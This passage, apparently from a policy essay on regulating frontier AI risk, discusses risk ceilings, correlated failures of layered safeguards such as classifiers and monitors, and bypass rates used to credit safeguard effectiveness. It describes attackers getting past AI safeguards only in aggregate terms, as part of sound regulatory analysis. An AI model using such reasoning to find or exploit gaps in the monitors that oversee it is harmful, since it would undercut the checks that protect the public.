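A regulator could instead start from the risk it will accept. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may create per month, for example at 1%, with outside assessors judging the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such caps in a scenario where the final model, without protection, would create about 57 times the permitted risk. Two safeguards that each miss 10% would appear to provide the necessary reduction if they were independent, but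 not if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the 57 illustrates the method and is not a measurement.

*CENTRY* (2026) starts with probabilities of risk based on a system's hardware and type of model, among other things. This lets a regulator begin without a track record, but someone still has to choose those probabilities.

### Is a rough number better than none?

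Critics can fairly accuse all these schemes of false precision. A guess can look like a measurement when it is written as a number, and people may copy it without asking where it came from. British reviewers of fuel-depot studies found this problem with LOPA's standard failure rates. In aviation, American rules require the most catastrophic kinds of aircraft failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail to support such numbers, but AI developers have no similar records for attacks.

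Murray and colleagues reply that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than qualitative ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. This check works better for cyberattacks, which are common, than for biological attacks, which are so rare that a wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades.

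EPA's rule values a scrubber at zero in the worst case. OpenAI's framework gives no number. Under the wording quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the group approves a release, it has in effect accepted the safeguards at whatever value the release requires, and outsiders cannot tell what that value is.

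This shows that a regulator must choose a value, but not that the value should be precise. If two safeguards each miss 10% and their correlation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the combined reduction is between 13-fold and 31-fold, so a regulator could defend a figure of "at least tenfold" but not "eighteenfold."

The regulator could therefore use a few broad bands, such as 3-fold, 10-fold, 30-fold and 100-fold, and always round down. Suppose a developer claims a 1,000-fold reduction from a classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor that misses 10%. Nobody has attacked the two together, so the regulator counts only the classifier, which leaves a 100-fold reduction. If attackers find two bypasses a year and the developer takes a week to close each one, the reduction falls to 21-fold, which the regulator rounds down to 10-fold. A developer that closed each bypass within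 a day would reach the 30-fold band.
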